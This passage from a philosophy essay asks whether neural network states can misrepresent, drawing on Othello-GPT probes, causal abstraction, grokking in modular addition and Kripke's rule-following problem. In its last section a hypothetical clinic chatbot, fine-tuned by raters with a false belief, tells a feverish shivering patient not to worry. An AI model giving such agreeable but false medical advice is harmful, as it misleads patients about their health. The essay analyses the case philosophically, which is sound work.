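| Opponent's (right) | No | A later step failed, or the probe extracts information the network doesn't use |

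Even if correcting F2 restores E2, a large enough change to the activations might have raised the probability of E2 for some other reason. Researchers can check whether random changes of the same size have the same effect, and whether probes still classify the neighbouring squares the same way.

The risk with a powerful probe is that it might work out the board from the moves by itself, since activations retain most of the information in the input. Its mistakes would then be mistakes in its own calculation. But on an untrained network, the two-layer probes still got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so they were not working out the whole board by themselves.

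### Whose standard?

The researcher had to supply two things to call F2 misread. One was p_Z, which came from applying the rules of Othello to the moves, and the other was the measure by which legal moves count as good outputs. Harding deliberately stipulates the task and defines representation relative to it. She leaves aside whether language models' states have any meaning independent of human interpretation.

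Which states matter can depend on how we measure performance. Li and colleagues trained a second version of Othello-GPT on championship games, where the players were trying to win. In the version trained on random games, the squares that strongly affected the preferred move were almost exactly those that made it legal. In the championship version, many other squares affected it too. An error about a corner disc might therefore leave the model's move legal but still keep it from choosing the move an expert would make.

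Philosophers disagree about whether an outside standard of this kind is enough. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes two positions. On one, a state can be correct or incorrect as long as people can assess it as such. On the other, the state must have the function of representing something, a function it might acquire through training.

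We can test whether a standard is up to the experimenter by changing it while leaving the network alone. Suppose the program that generated the training games had a bug and never recoloured discs along diagonals. The network would learn to play this other game. A researcher who used the official rules to work out p_Z would find many errors in the network's board, and correcting them would make its moves more legal by those rules but make it worse at predicting the games it had learned from. A second researcher could work out p_Z from the buggy rules instead, and Harding's definitions allow both to be right, each relative to a different task. Still, it seems natural to say that the first researcher used the wrong labels for this network. If so, the standard isn't entirely up to the experimenter, and something about the network or its history has to help determine it.

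The network's own behaviour is one possible source of a standard of error. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc at the fifth layer, and the network had restored it by the sixth. The later layer could recover the disc from the moves, which the researchers had not altered, so the restoration does not show that the network treated the change as a mistake. This kind of correction only brings back the state that the network would normally compute, so it would not fix a square that the network gets wrong at every layer.

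### Content from causal role

Perhaps a state's place in the network's computation is enough to give it content, without a task or a measure of success. The best basis for this view is *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, in which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. In a simple algorithm for this, a variable B₁ records whether the first two objects match, B₂ records whether the second two match, and the answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ agree. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network in which two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and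 max(0, x₂ − x₁) for the first pair. Inputs of 5 and 5 set both units to 0, while inputs of 3 and 5 set them to 0 and 2. The two units are equal exactly when the objects match, so together they serve as B₁.

The general condition is that

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The mapping ω turns i into the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The condition holds for i if intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as running the algorithm with the translated intervention. When it holds for all the relevant interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

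Assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content, what sets B₂ and what depends on it make it represent that the second two objects match. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the part of the network that plays the same causal role as B₂ inherits this content.

The same reasoning applies to Othello-GPT. An algorithm could have a variable for each square, set these variables from the list of moves and use them to find the legal moves. Changing the network's state for F2 has nearly the same effects as changing the algorithm's variable for F2, so the state inherits the content that there is an opposing disc on F2. The network's state can also be false, as when the algorithm sets F2 to "opponent's" after a list of moves but the network is in the state that plays the role of "player's own". We can say all this without mentioning what the network is for or how well it performs. An opponent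 of the norm claim who argues this way goes further than Geiger and colleagues, who don't claim that causal role is all there is to content.

### Rival algorithms and rival contents

Geiger and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a network that makes mistakes doesn't match the algorithm perfectly, and that some other algorithm will. Suppose Othello-GPT gets F2 wrong after 3 lists of moves out of 10,000. An algorithm that follows the rules of Othello matches its state in 9,997 cases. One that adds those three exceptions to the rules matches it every time, and by that algorithm's standard the network never misrepresents F2. The horse detector had the same problem when we allowed it to represent "any of the 140 images that set it off". Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to require giving priority to an algorithm that may fit the network less well.

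An opponent of the norm claim can justify this priority by appealing to predictive accuracy. The list of exceptions is useless for predicting the next 10,000 games, while the ordinary rules are simpler and will be right about nearly all of them. Which algorithm predicts better is a question of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what the network ought to do.

That works for scattered errors but not for systematic ones. Suppose the network never registers the change of colour when a move traps four or more discs along a diagonal. An algorithm with this quirk built in is only slightly longer than the rules of Othello and predicts the network's states better. If we judge by prediction, the network implements this algorithm, and does so perfectly. An Othello player who said that the network gets long diagonals wrong would be relying on the rules of the game, which the network's causal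 structure doesn't contain.

The opponent could appeal to causes outside the network. The program that generated the games had to track an actual board, where discs on long diagonals changed colour like any others, and the state could be about that board. This is reasonable, but then the content no longer comes only from the state's role in the network. It also raises the old question of why the state represents the actual disc on F2 and not the slightly different condition it correlates with best.

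Even if we settle on an algorithm, there may be more than one candidate for what its variables represent. If White had always moved first in Othello, and the colours were swapped throughout, every list of moves would be the same, and so would the trained network. The network can therefore represent a disc as belonging to the first player, but nothing in its causal structure could make a state mean "black" rather than "white". Its causal structure also can't make its states represent discs on a board rather than anything else that follows the same rules, such as 64 households that change allegiance when rivals flank them. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming what the inputs and outputs represent. For Othello-GPT, that means assuming that the token "E2" already stands for a square, which it does because of how people write down their games.

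The activations might also be read as representing something narrower than "opposing disc on F2", such as "disc that Black can trap by playing E2". A researcher can try to separate these readings by finding positions where only one of the two descriptions is true. Harding accepts that when an intervention can't change information about one property without changing information about another, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

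### When every network implements every algorithm

Causal abstraction also depends on which mappings we allow between activations and variables. Trained networks usually spread information about a variable over many units, so researchers have to transform the activation, for instance by rotating it, to find the part that carries this information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the transformation can be as complicated as we like, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. According to Geiger and colleagues' summary of these assumptions, the network must produce the right outputs, be large enough to hold the algorithm, and lose almost no information from one layer to the next.

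This is roughly because a complicated enough mapping can work like a huge lookup table. If every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input, and the mapping can look up the values that the algorithm's variables would have for that input. When someone changes one of these values, the mapping looks up an activation from which the later layers will produce the required answer. The mapping therefore carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

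In practice, Sutter and colleagues could map even untrained language models onto an algorithm for working out who received something, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They took the value of a variable from one input, inserted it while the model processed another, and checked whether the output matched the algorithm's. With a flexible mapping, the outputs matched 100% of the time, although the models had learned nothing. If causal role alone determined content, and any mapping were acceptable, these random networks would represent the people in the sentence.

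One remedy is to limit how complex the mappings can be, for example by allowing only linear ones. Sutter and colleagues found that models needed less complicated mappings as training went on, so a limit would at least distinguish trained models from untrained ones. But they see no principled way to choose the limit. A strict one would also exclude some small networks that store information non-linearly.

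Another difficulty with the rule is that whether a state is linear depends on how the researcher describes what it represents. Othello-GPT's representation of the board was non-linear when squares were described as black or white, but linear when they were described as "mine" or "yours". Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The unit can be described as a non-linear representation of distance or as a linear representation of distance squared, the quantity in Newton's law.

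Geiger and colleagues would accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if a complicated mapping links the two, but they doubt that such mappings explain much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs, which an arbitrary table can't do. For example, a child who compares shapes and faces by a general method should also be able to compare arrows pointing up and down. By this standard, the evidence for a board in Othello-GPT is much better than the evidence from the random networks. When Li and colleagues altered the activations to match boards that no legal game could reach, the network still produced the right moves, so their probe had found something that generalises. Vafa and colleagues' results count against a stronger claim, because when their Othello models learned new tasks, the legal moves predicted the models' behaviour better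 than the board did.

Opponents of the norm claim can accept a restriction to simple mappings without conceding anything. Each layer begins by multiplying the activation by its weights, which gives a causal reason to expect the network to use information in a form that such a multiplication can easily extract. The restriction rules out arbitrary tables and therefore most of the absurd results. It doesn't solve the problem of the long diagonals, because a linear mapping could fit the algorithm that contains the mistake just as easily as it could fit the rules of Othello.

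## A network that adds modulo 113: dispositions and rules

Because researchers already knew the rules of Othello, they could say that Othello-GPT had a square wrong. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar question about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He asked what fact about a person makes it true that she means addition by "plus", so that some of her answers are right and others wrong. This question is easier to examine in a small network that adds, because researchers can list every answer it would give and know roughly how it finds them.

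### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. This kind of addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. If the total is 113 or more, one subtracts 113, so 68 + 57 gives 12 instead of 125. The inputs run from 0 to 112, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of these, about 3,831, and tested it on the rest.

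At first the network learned the training pairs perfectly but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". By examining the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out the trained network's method:

1. It places each number *a* on a circle, at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. It does this on five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of a turn.
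2. It finds the point for *a* + *b* using identities such as cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) on every circle and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

The wrapping happens automatically because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns. The table shows some scores for 68 + 57, with the five circles weighted equally for simplicity.

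| Possible answer | Score on the *k* = 14 circle | Total for all five circles |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 0.67 | −0.43 |

On the *k* = 14 circle alone, 4 scores almost as well as 12, because the eight steps between them come to 112/113 of a turn, but the other circles separate them. Nanda and colleagues found that the network performed clearly worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output. Removing everything else lowered its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by 70%.

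### One algorithm or several

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the Clock and reports that slightly different networks use another, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and gets the answer from the "slice" that contains the midpoint. The midpoint doesn't determine the answer when the two points are opposite, because it is then always the centre of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, though their sums are 8 and 10. One Pizza network that added modulo 59 had an accuracy of 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues restricted it to a single circle, and 91.4% with three circles.

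Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined two networks trained by Zhong and colleagues, supposedly one of each kind, and found that the activations in both formed the same disc, as expected from averaging. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, much as two programs can use the same strategy to search a graph while storing the graph differently.

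Networks that share an algorithm can still carry it out differently. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed only how training adjusted the weights, and the effective number of units used in one layer rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256.

### Plus and quus

Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. When asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, define as follows:

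x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits addition, and if she meant quus, she should now answer 5. She may reply that she was following instructions, such as counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. He accepts that 68 and 57 make 125 but asks what makes "plus" mean addition when she uses it.

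Quus itself would not fit the network's training, because about three quarters of all pairs include a number of 57 or more. But suppose the training set happened to leave out the pair (68, 57), as it left out 70% of pairs. We can then define a rival that agrees with addition on every training pair:

x ⊕ y = 5 if x = 68 and y = 57, and (x + y) mod 113 otherwise.

Each of the roughly 8,938 pairs outside the training data could have any of 113 answers, so 113^8,938 functions fit the training data, a number with over 18,000 digits. Real networks sometimes compute one of these functions instead of addition. Early in training, Nanda and colleagues' network matched addition on the training pairs but on few others. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that whether an individual run generalises can depend on the random seed and the numerical environment.

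Suppose a trained network answers 5 to 68 + 57 and gets every other sum right. It may have added wrongly or followed ⊕ correctly.

### What a complete list of answers settles

One reply to the sceptic is that the person would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. On a dispositional theory of meaning, what she means by "plus" depends on what she would answer as well as what she has answered. Kripke objected that her dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are so long that she would die before adding them. He also pointed out that people are disposed to make mistakes. On the simplest version of the theory, someone who regularly forgets to carry would mean some other function and compute it perfectly. Finally, he argued that dispositions determine what she will say, while meaning addition is supposed to determine what she should say.

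The objection about finiteness does not apply to the network, because anyone can run it on all 12,769 pairs, and there are no further inputs on which two rules could differ. We also know the mechanism behind its answers. But the complete list of answers makes the problem of mistakes more obvious. If the entry for (68, 57) is 5, the list matches ⊕ exactly, so the simple theory implies that the network computes ⊕. On that theory, the network could never make an error, for the same reason that the horse detector could never misfire when we chose its best correlate as its content.

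The list also doesn't determine which numbers the inputs stand for. Suppose we read every token as three times its usual value, modulo 113. Then "68", "57" and "12" stand for 91, 58 and 36, and 91 + 58 is 36 modulo 113. If the network adds perfectly, every other entry is also correct on this reading, and the same is true for any multiplier from 1 to 112.

Language models can receive numbers of any length, so the objection about finiteness still applies to them. Barman and colleagues argue that success on a finite test can't establish that a model has learned a rule. In one experiment, they gave models an explicit rule for column addition and asked them to apply it one digit at a time. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums right but recorded the steps correctly in only 24 of those. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39% of the sums right.

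Barman and colleagues expect a system that has learned a rule to lose accuracy gradually on longer numbers, for reasons such as limited memory. They take a sudden collapse beyond the lengths used in training as a sign that the system learned something narrower. Such a collapse is reasonable evidence about what a model has learned, but it doesn't support Kripke's argument, which would apply equally to a model that had never failed a test. We can count the wrong sums as failures only if we assume that the rule was addition.

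### Idealised dispositions

A defender of dispositions can appeal to what the network would answer without interference. Suppose remnants of memorised pairs caused the network to answer 5, but it would answer 12 if researchers removed everything except the five key frequencies. We could then say that the network was adding and that the remnants caused an error.

Treating one part as the network's method and another as interference is hard to justify. To track memorisation during training, Nanda and colleagues also removed the key frequencies and kept the rest. Early on, the network still did well on the training pairs without those frequencies. Someone who took memorisation as the ideal could therefore call the beginnings of the circular method interference.

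In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), idealised models extracted from overfitted networks were much more accurate than the networks themselves. If the idealised model determines which function a network computes, such a network may already be adding, but making many mistakes. If its actual answers determine the function, it isn't adding and has made no mistakes. Defining ideal conditions as those in which the network gives the right sum would assume the standard the theory was supposed to provide.

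### The simplest algorithm that fits the mechanism

We might use simplicity to decide which parts to count as interference. Imagine two networks that give the same answers, including 5 for 68 + 57. The first has units that respond only to this pair and push the output towards 5. The second has no such units, but its weights are slightly off, so 5 happens to score higher than 12. In the first network, the exception is part of how it works, so ⊕ describes its method well. In the second, no part corresponds to the exception, and it seems right to say that the network adds but gets this sum wrong.

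This is an advantage over the simple dispositional theory, which can't distinguish the two. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives a similar reason for looking inside a network. One that tells cats from dogs may conform equally well to a rule about their ears and a rule about their pupils. Following the philosopher Martin Davies, the paper looks for a kind of tacit knowledge that requires more than conforming to a rule.

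Training, as well as the researcher, may favour simplicity. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise unless training penalised large weights or similarly constrained them, and the circular method needs smaller weights than memorisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that only two families of circuits matter to the loss in modular addition, one that generalises and one that memorises. We therefore have a causal reason to expect training to produce a compact method, without assuming that the network ought to have one.

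Systematic failures are harder to deal with, as they were for Othello's long diagonals. The Pizza network with a single circle got about two thirds of its sums wrong. If the simplest algorithm that fits its mechanism is the Pizza algorithm with one circle, then those wrong answers are what the algorithm should produce. On McCracken and colleagues' more abstract description, a network combines several rough indications of the sum, and we could say this one had too few to add correctly. Both descriptions may fit the mechanism, so the mechanism alone doesn't determine which we should use to identify errors.

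### The training objective

We could instead look at what training rewarded, which was right answers for the training pairs. Those pairs did not include (68, 57), so training never penalised 5 as an answer to that sum, and ⊕ would have scored exactly as well as addition. Similarly, snapping at flies and snapping at small dark things fed the frog equally well.

A defender of this reply can point out that the labels presumably came from a program that added each pair modulo 113, and that this program would have given 12 for the missing pair. This provides a standard independent of the network's answers. But suppose the program had a hidden fault that would have produced 5 for this pair alone. Unlike the bug in the Othello program, the fault never affected the training data. We would say that the researchers meant to train the network to add, and would hardly conclude that they had trained it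 to compute ⊕. The sceptic can then ask what makes it true that the researchers meant addition.

### The people who use the network

Kripke's own answer is that the standard comes from other people. Nothing about a person in isolation makes 125 the right answer, but she belongs to a community that teaches addition and corrects people who answer 5. Fenoglio (2026) applies this to language models in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that no fact about an isolated system determines the correct way to continue, and that only the people who receive a model's outputs can hold those outputs to a standard. Barman and colleagues add that other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a model under test is compared only with a fixed record of their past judgements.

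According to this reply, 5 is an error if engineers use the network for addition. But someone designing a cipher might want a table that matches addition everywhere except at one secret entry, where it gives 5. For her, 5 would be correct, even though the network's mechanism and training were the same. So the users' practice determines what counts as an error for them, but not what the network itself represents.

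Fenoglio would accept this result, since he thinks it is a mistake to look for meaning inside the system. But his argument relies on the claim that facts about an isolated system are not enough, and the small network gives some reason to doubt that claim. Facts about the mechanism seem to distinguish a failed addition from a deliberate-looking exception, at least in easy cases.

### Correctness without obligation

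Kripke persuaded many philosophers that meaning is normative by arguing that dispositions don't determine what someone *should* say. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object that correctness doesn't by itself imply any obligation. If "plus" means addition, then 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to give it. Similarly, a child can be too short for a fairground ride without being obliged to be taller. Someone might also have good reason to give a thief the wrong sum when he asks for the code to a safe, and still mean addition by "plus".

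Defenders of normativity can reply that a wrong answer is defective in a way that a short child is not. Those who agree with Hattiangadi can accept this for someone who is trying to add, but that person's reason to get the sum right then comes from their aim, not from the meaning of "plus".

Glüer and Wikforss also distinguish between norms that follow from content and norms that determine it. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) traces linguistic norms to the social function of language and says that meaning grounds these norms, not the reverse. It presents this as a solution to the rule-following paradox, but norms that depend on what someone means can't also determine whether she means addition or quus. Against norms that are supposed to determine content, Glüer and Wikforss argue that a rule can guide someone only if she already has an attitude towards it, such as an intention to follow it. That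 attitude itself has content, so following rules can't be the source of all content.

If this objection is right, it defeats the stronger version of the norm claim, which says that a state has content only if something ought to be done. A network would find that condition especially hard to meet, because it is hard to see how a network could be obliged to answer 12. The objection doesn't defeat the weaker version, which says that causes and resemblance can't determine content without a standard of correctness. Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss can all agree that 5 is incorrect if the network is adding, but we still need to know whether it is adding.

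## A text-trained chatbot used as a medical adviser: where the standard of correctness comes from

If the addition network answers 5 to 68 + 57, engineers who use it to add can call that a mistake, while someone designing a cipher can call it correct. Under a theory that bases content on functions, we could decide who is right if we could determine what the network's parts are for. That is harder for a network than for a frog's brain, because natural selection didn't shape the network's parts and no engineer planned them.

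Suppose a chatbot that learned only from text now advises patients at a clinic. One direction in its activation space seems to track fever. The value along this direction is high when a user writes "I'm burning up and the thermometer says 39.4", even though the message doesn't contain the word "fever", and low when the user seems not to have a fever. Suppose also that researchers have found that changing this value changes the chatbot's advice.

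The state might represent that the user has a fever, or only that the message describes one. If the thermometer is broken and the user is well, the first content is false and the second is true.

### How text could connect a state to fevers

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same question about the vectors in language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They retell a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers them both. The octopus knows nothing about coconuts except how the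 signal for "coconut" combines with other signals, so its messages seem to have meaning only for the people who read them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can have internal states that are about the world, which the octopus seems to lack. The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must have suitable causal and informational relations to the thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

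The fever state meets the first condition fairly easily. People had fevers and wrote about them, and the chatbot learned from what they wrote. This link is indirect, but most people also know about enriched uranium only from others, and their thoughts are still about uranium. In a later blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that language models, unlike animals, depend completely on such links. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) attributes to the models a more modest kind of reference, derived from how people use language to deal with the world.

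But the fever state also carries information about the word "fever" and about what writers believed about fevers. The second condition has to determine which of these the state represents, because the first doesn't, just as correlation didn't determine what the horse detector represents.

### What predicting the next word selects for

A part has an etiological function if it is there because of something it did in the past. Millikan's account of the frog uses functions of this kind, and Coelho Mollo and Millière also draw on Nicholas Shea's theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). For Shea, a system's internal states represent when the system uses a correlation or structural correspondence between those states and the world to carry out its tasks. A result counts as one of the system's tasks only if the system achieves it robustly and a process such as natural selection or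 learning from feedback has stabilised the behaviour that achieves it.

In the first stage of training, success means predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's proximate function and distinguish it from ultimate functions, which a model performs by predicting tokens. Their best example is a model like Othello-GPT. Tracking the board helps it predict the next move, so training may select states because they track the board. They make this argument tentatively, and mainly for domains with strict rules.

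Medicine is a less favourable case than Othello because medical writing is often wrong, whereas every list of Othello moves fits some position on the board. Suppose that 1,000 training passages describe people with a raised temperature. In 900, the writer recognises the fever and then writes about treating it. In the other 100, the patient is shivering, and the writer wrongly believes that someone who feels cold can't have a fever. A state that was high for all 1,000 patients would lead the model to predict the wrong words in those 100 passages. A state that was high only when the writer would recognise a fever would lead to the right prediction in all 1,000, so training to predict text favours the second state.

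Considerations like these support the ICML paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026), which accepts the same general theory of content but argues that language models have trouble meeting the theory's condition about selection. It concludes that if a model has only learned to predict text, its states represent co-occurrence statistics. On this view, the fever state represents which words tend to appear together in writing about fevers.

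A defender of world-directed content can point out that the people who wrote the 900 passages described fevers because their patients had them. Fevers therefore help explain why the state was useful, even if the words explain it more completely. The same problem arose over whether the frog's state represents food or small dark things.

### Fine-tuning for accuracy or for agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot further after it has learned to predict text. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred answers more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank answers only by truthfulness. If internal states survive this training because they help the model give true answers, their success depends on how the world is, so they acquire the function of tracking it. They can have that function even if the model sometimes gets things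 wrong.

Their example uses a method called direct preference optimisation, and its formula shows where the world comes in. For each pair of answers, training reduces

L = −log σ(β[d(preferred) − d(rejected)]).

d(answer) is the natural logarithm of the answer's current probability divided by its probability when this stage of training began. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, which we can set to 1.

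Suppose a shivering user asks whether she might have a fever. Answer A says that she might, which is true. Answer B says that someone who feels cold can't have one. The raters share this false belief, so they prefer B. If the model makes B twice as probable and A half as probable, the difference in brackets is log 2 − log ½ = log 4, so σ is 0.8 and L is 0.22. If the model does the opposite, σ is 0.2 and L is 1.61, so training to reduce L favours B.

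If the raters had preferred A, the same formula would have favoured A. The formula has no term for fevers, so fevers can affect this stage of training only through the raters' preferences.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations toward the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of the model's answers. The fever state would then represent roughly what people like the raters take to be a fever. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* similarly requires anyone who thinks such states are about the world to show that training selects them because of how the world is, and not purely because of how people represent it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that a language model's history of selection gets its connection to the world from human raters. *Do Large Language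 Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) emphasises that the raters can also distort that connection.

One answer is that the organisers asked the raters to judge truth, so a rater with a false belief has applied the right standard badly, just as a teacher who marks a correct sum as wrong is still teaching arithmetic. This answer relies on the organisers' intentions, and Fodor objected to Dretske's appeal to a teacher because intentions already have content. The objection is weaker here because Dretske wanted to explain content in general, whereas someone explaining the content of a chatbot's states can take the content of human intentions for granted. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that a state can depend on people to acquire its content and still have that content whatever anyone now thinks about it.

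But appealing to intentions changes the theory. The standard of correctness no longer comes only from what training selected for, because training selected for agreement with the raters even when they were wrong.

We might also compare the chatbot with a child whose parents taught her that people who feel cold can't have a fever. She seems to have a false belief about fevers rather than a true one about her parents' opinions. But she can take a shivering friend's temperature and change her mind, while the chatbot's weights normally stay fixed once the clinic starts using it.

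Developers could remove much of the difficulty by rewarding answers that agree with patients' measured temperatures. Answers based on the false belief would then earn less reward, so training would select for a state that tracks temperature. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting cases are now robots whose training links perception, action and success. The evidence that a state is about the world may therefore depend less on whether a system learned from text than on what its developers used to check its answers.

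In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod also finds it odd that fine-tuning, a comparatively minor step that doesn't explain why language models are so impressive, should determine whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Simple animals have states with content, and a complicated system could produce impressive outputs without any.

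A reader of the blog post asks about simple industrial controllers, which engineers also adjust until their internal states guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for representation, a great many machines have representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they claim only that such states have content, not that the system has a mind or understands anything.

### Functions that come from use

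A chatbot is also a product, and products often get their functions from the people who make and use them. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) applies this idea to the parts of a network. An AI system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something, and a part of the system has one if it contributes to what the whole system is for. If the clinic uses the chatbot to give sound advice, and the fever state helps by carrying information about fevers, carrying that information is the state's function, regardless of what training rewarded.

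Hurshman (2024) argued that the parts of an opaque network can't get functions from anyone's intentions, because the engineers don't know what the parts do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* answers with an example from ancient Rome. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals help it survive by forming plates, so forming plates is their function. Similarly, the clinic can give the fever state a function without knowing that the state exists.

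Deployment functions resemble role functions, a notion from the work of Robert Cummins. A part's role function is its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. This is a weaker notion, because the system need not be supposed to have that capacity. Suppose a researcher wants to explain how the chatbot misleads shivering users. The low value of the fever state contributes to this, so misleading them is part of its role, and it performs that role perfectly. The deployment account instead starts with what people want the chatbot to do. The clinic wants sound advice, so a part that stops making its usual contribution to that advice has malfunctioned.

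The example of the concrete is convincing about functions in general, but it doesn't settle the hardest question about content. Chemists can discover what the minerals do without deciding what anything is about. The fever state, however, contributes by carrying information, and in most conversations that information is about both fevers and descriptions of fevers. The clinic cares about its patients rather than how they write, which is a reason to say the state represents fevers, although it helps a patient only by responding to what she writes.

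The case of the shivering user also shows that the chatbot can be wrong without its fever state being wrong. Suppose the state always has a low value for patients who feel cold, and the chatbot therefore gives them bad advice by the clinic's standard. The state may still accurately represent fever in people who feel hot, while the chatbot has no state for other fevers. Similarly, a hospital whose only equipment is a heart monitor will miss kidney disease even if the monitor works properly. To call the fever state mistaken, we would have to show that it contributes to good advice by tracking fever in general, but the cases in which it succeeds are equally consistent with its tracking fever only in people who feel hot.

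### The history of the word "fever"

Other philosophers look beyond the system's training and present use to the history of the language it learned. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called SmartCredit that rejects Lucie's mortgage application because her credit score is only 550. She wants to know what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her every weight in the network, but that doesn't answer her question. With other training data, the same initial program might have ended up assessing people's politics. SmartCredit learned by adjusting its weights to match the scores that human assessors had given applicants in millions of old cases.

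Cappelen and Dever are externalists: they think content depends partly on facts outside the system. They start from Kripke's other well-known theory, that a name refers to whatever a chain of earlier uses leads back to, even if the speaker knows little about it. They argue that existing versions of externalism rely too heavily on features peculiar to humans, and they look for more abstract versions that could apply to AI. They explain what a predicate such as "high risk" means mainly by the system's causal history, and they use functions to explain how the system applies a predicate to a particular person.

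Externalism easily explains how the raters' belief can be false. People who believed that whales were fish were wrong because they were still talking about whales. In the same way, the raters were talking about fevers when they denied that a cold person could have one. If the chatbot inherits the word "fever" from people like them, it can inherit their mistake and still be referring to fevers.

As Rhee explains, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this reasoning to language models, arguing that the strings a model learns from have natural histories of referring to things. Koch argues that a model's use of names can continue the chains of reference in its training data. In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replies to Mandelkern and Linzen that a word's natural history doesn't in general explain why it refers to what it does. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are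 Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have literal meaning only if the system that produces them has certain intentions, which language models plausibly lack. They also reject the reply that a model's words can get their meaning through deference to other speakers.

These arguments concern words, and the fever state isn't a word. It can be active in a conversation where nobody uses the word "fever". An externalist could say that the state inherits the word's content because it makes the chatbot more likely to write "fever", but the state presumably makes "paracetamol" and "flu" more likely too. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead explain the content of internal states first, and then say that the model's words get their meaning from the states that produce them.

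### Which accounts find a mistake?

Suppose the clinic's chatbot, fine-tuned by raters with the false belief, talks to a woman who is shivering and has a temperature of 39.4°. The fever state has a low value, which we can read as "no fever", and the chatbot tells her not to worry. None of the works above discusses this case, so the table applies their accounts to it. For the first row, suppose instead that the model was never fine-tuned.

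| Source of the content | What the state represents | Is it mistaken about her? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of text alone (*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*) | Which words go together in writing about fever | Only if it gets the words wrong |
| Fine-tuning by people (*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*) | What people like the raters take to be a fever | No |
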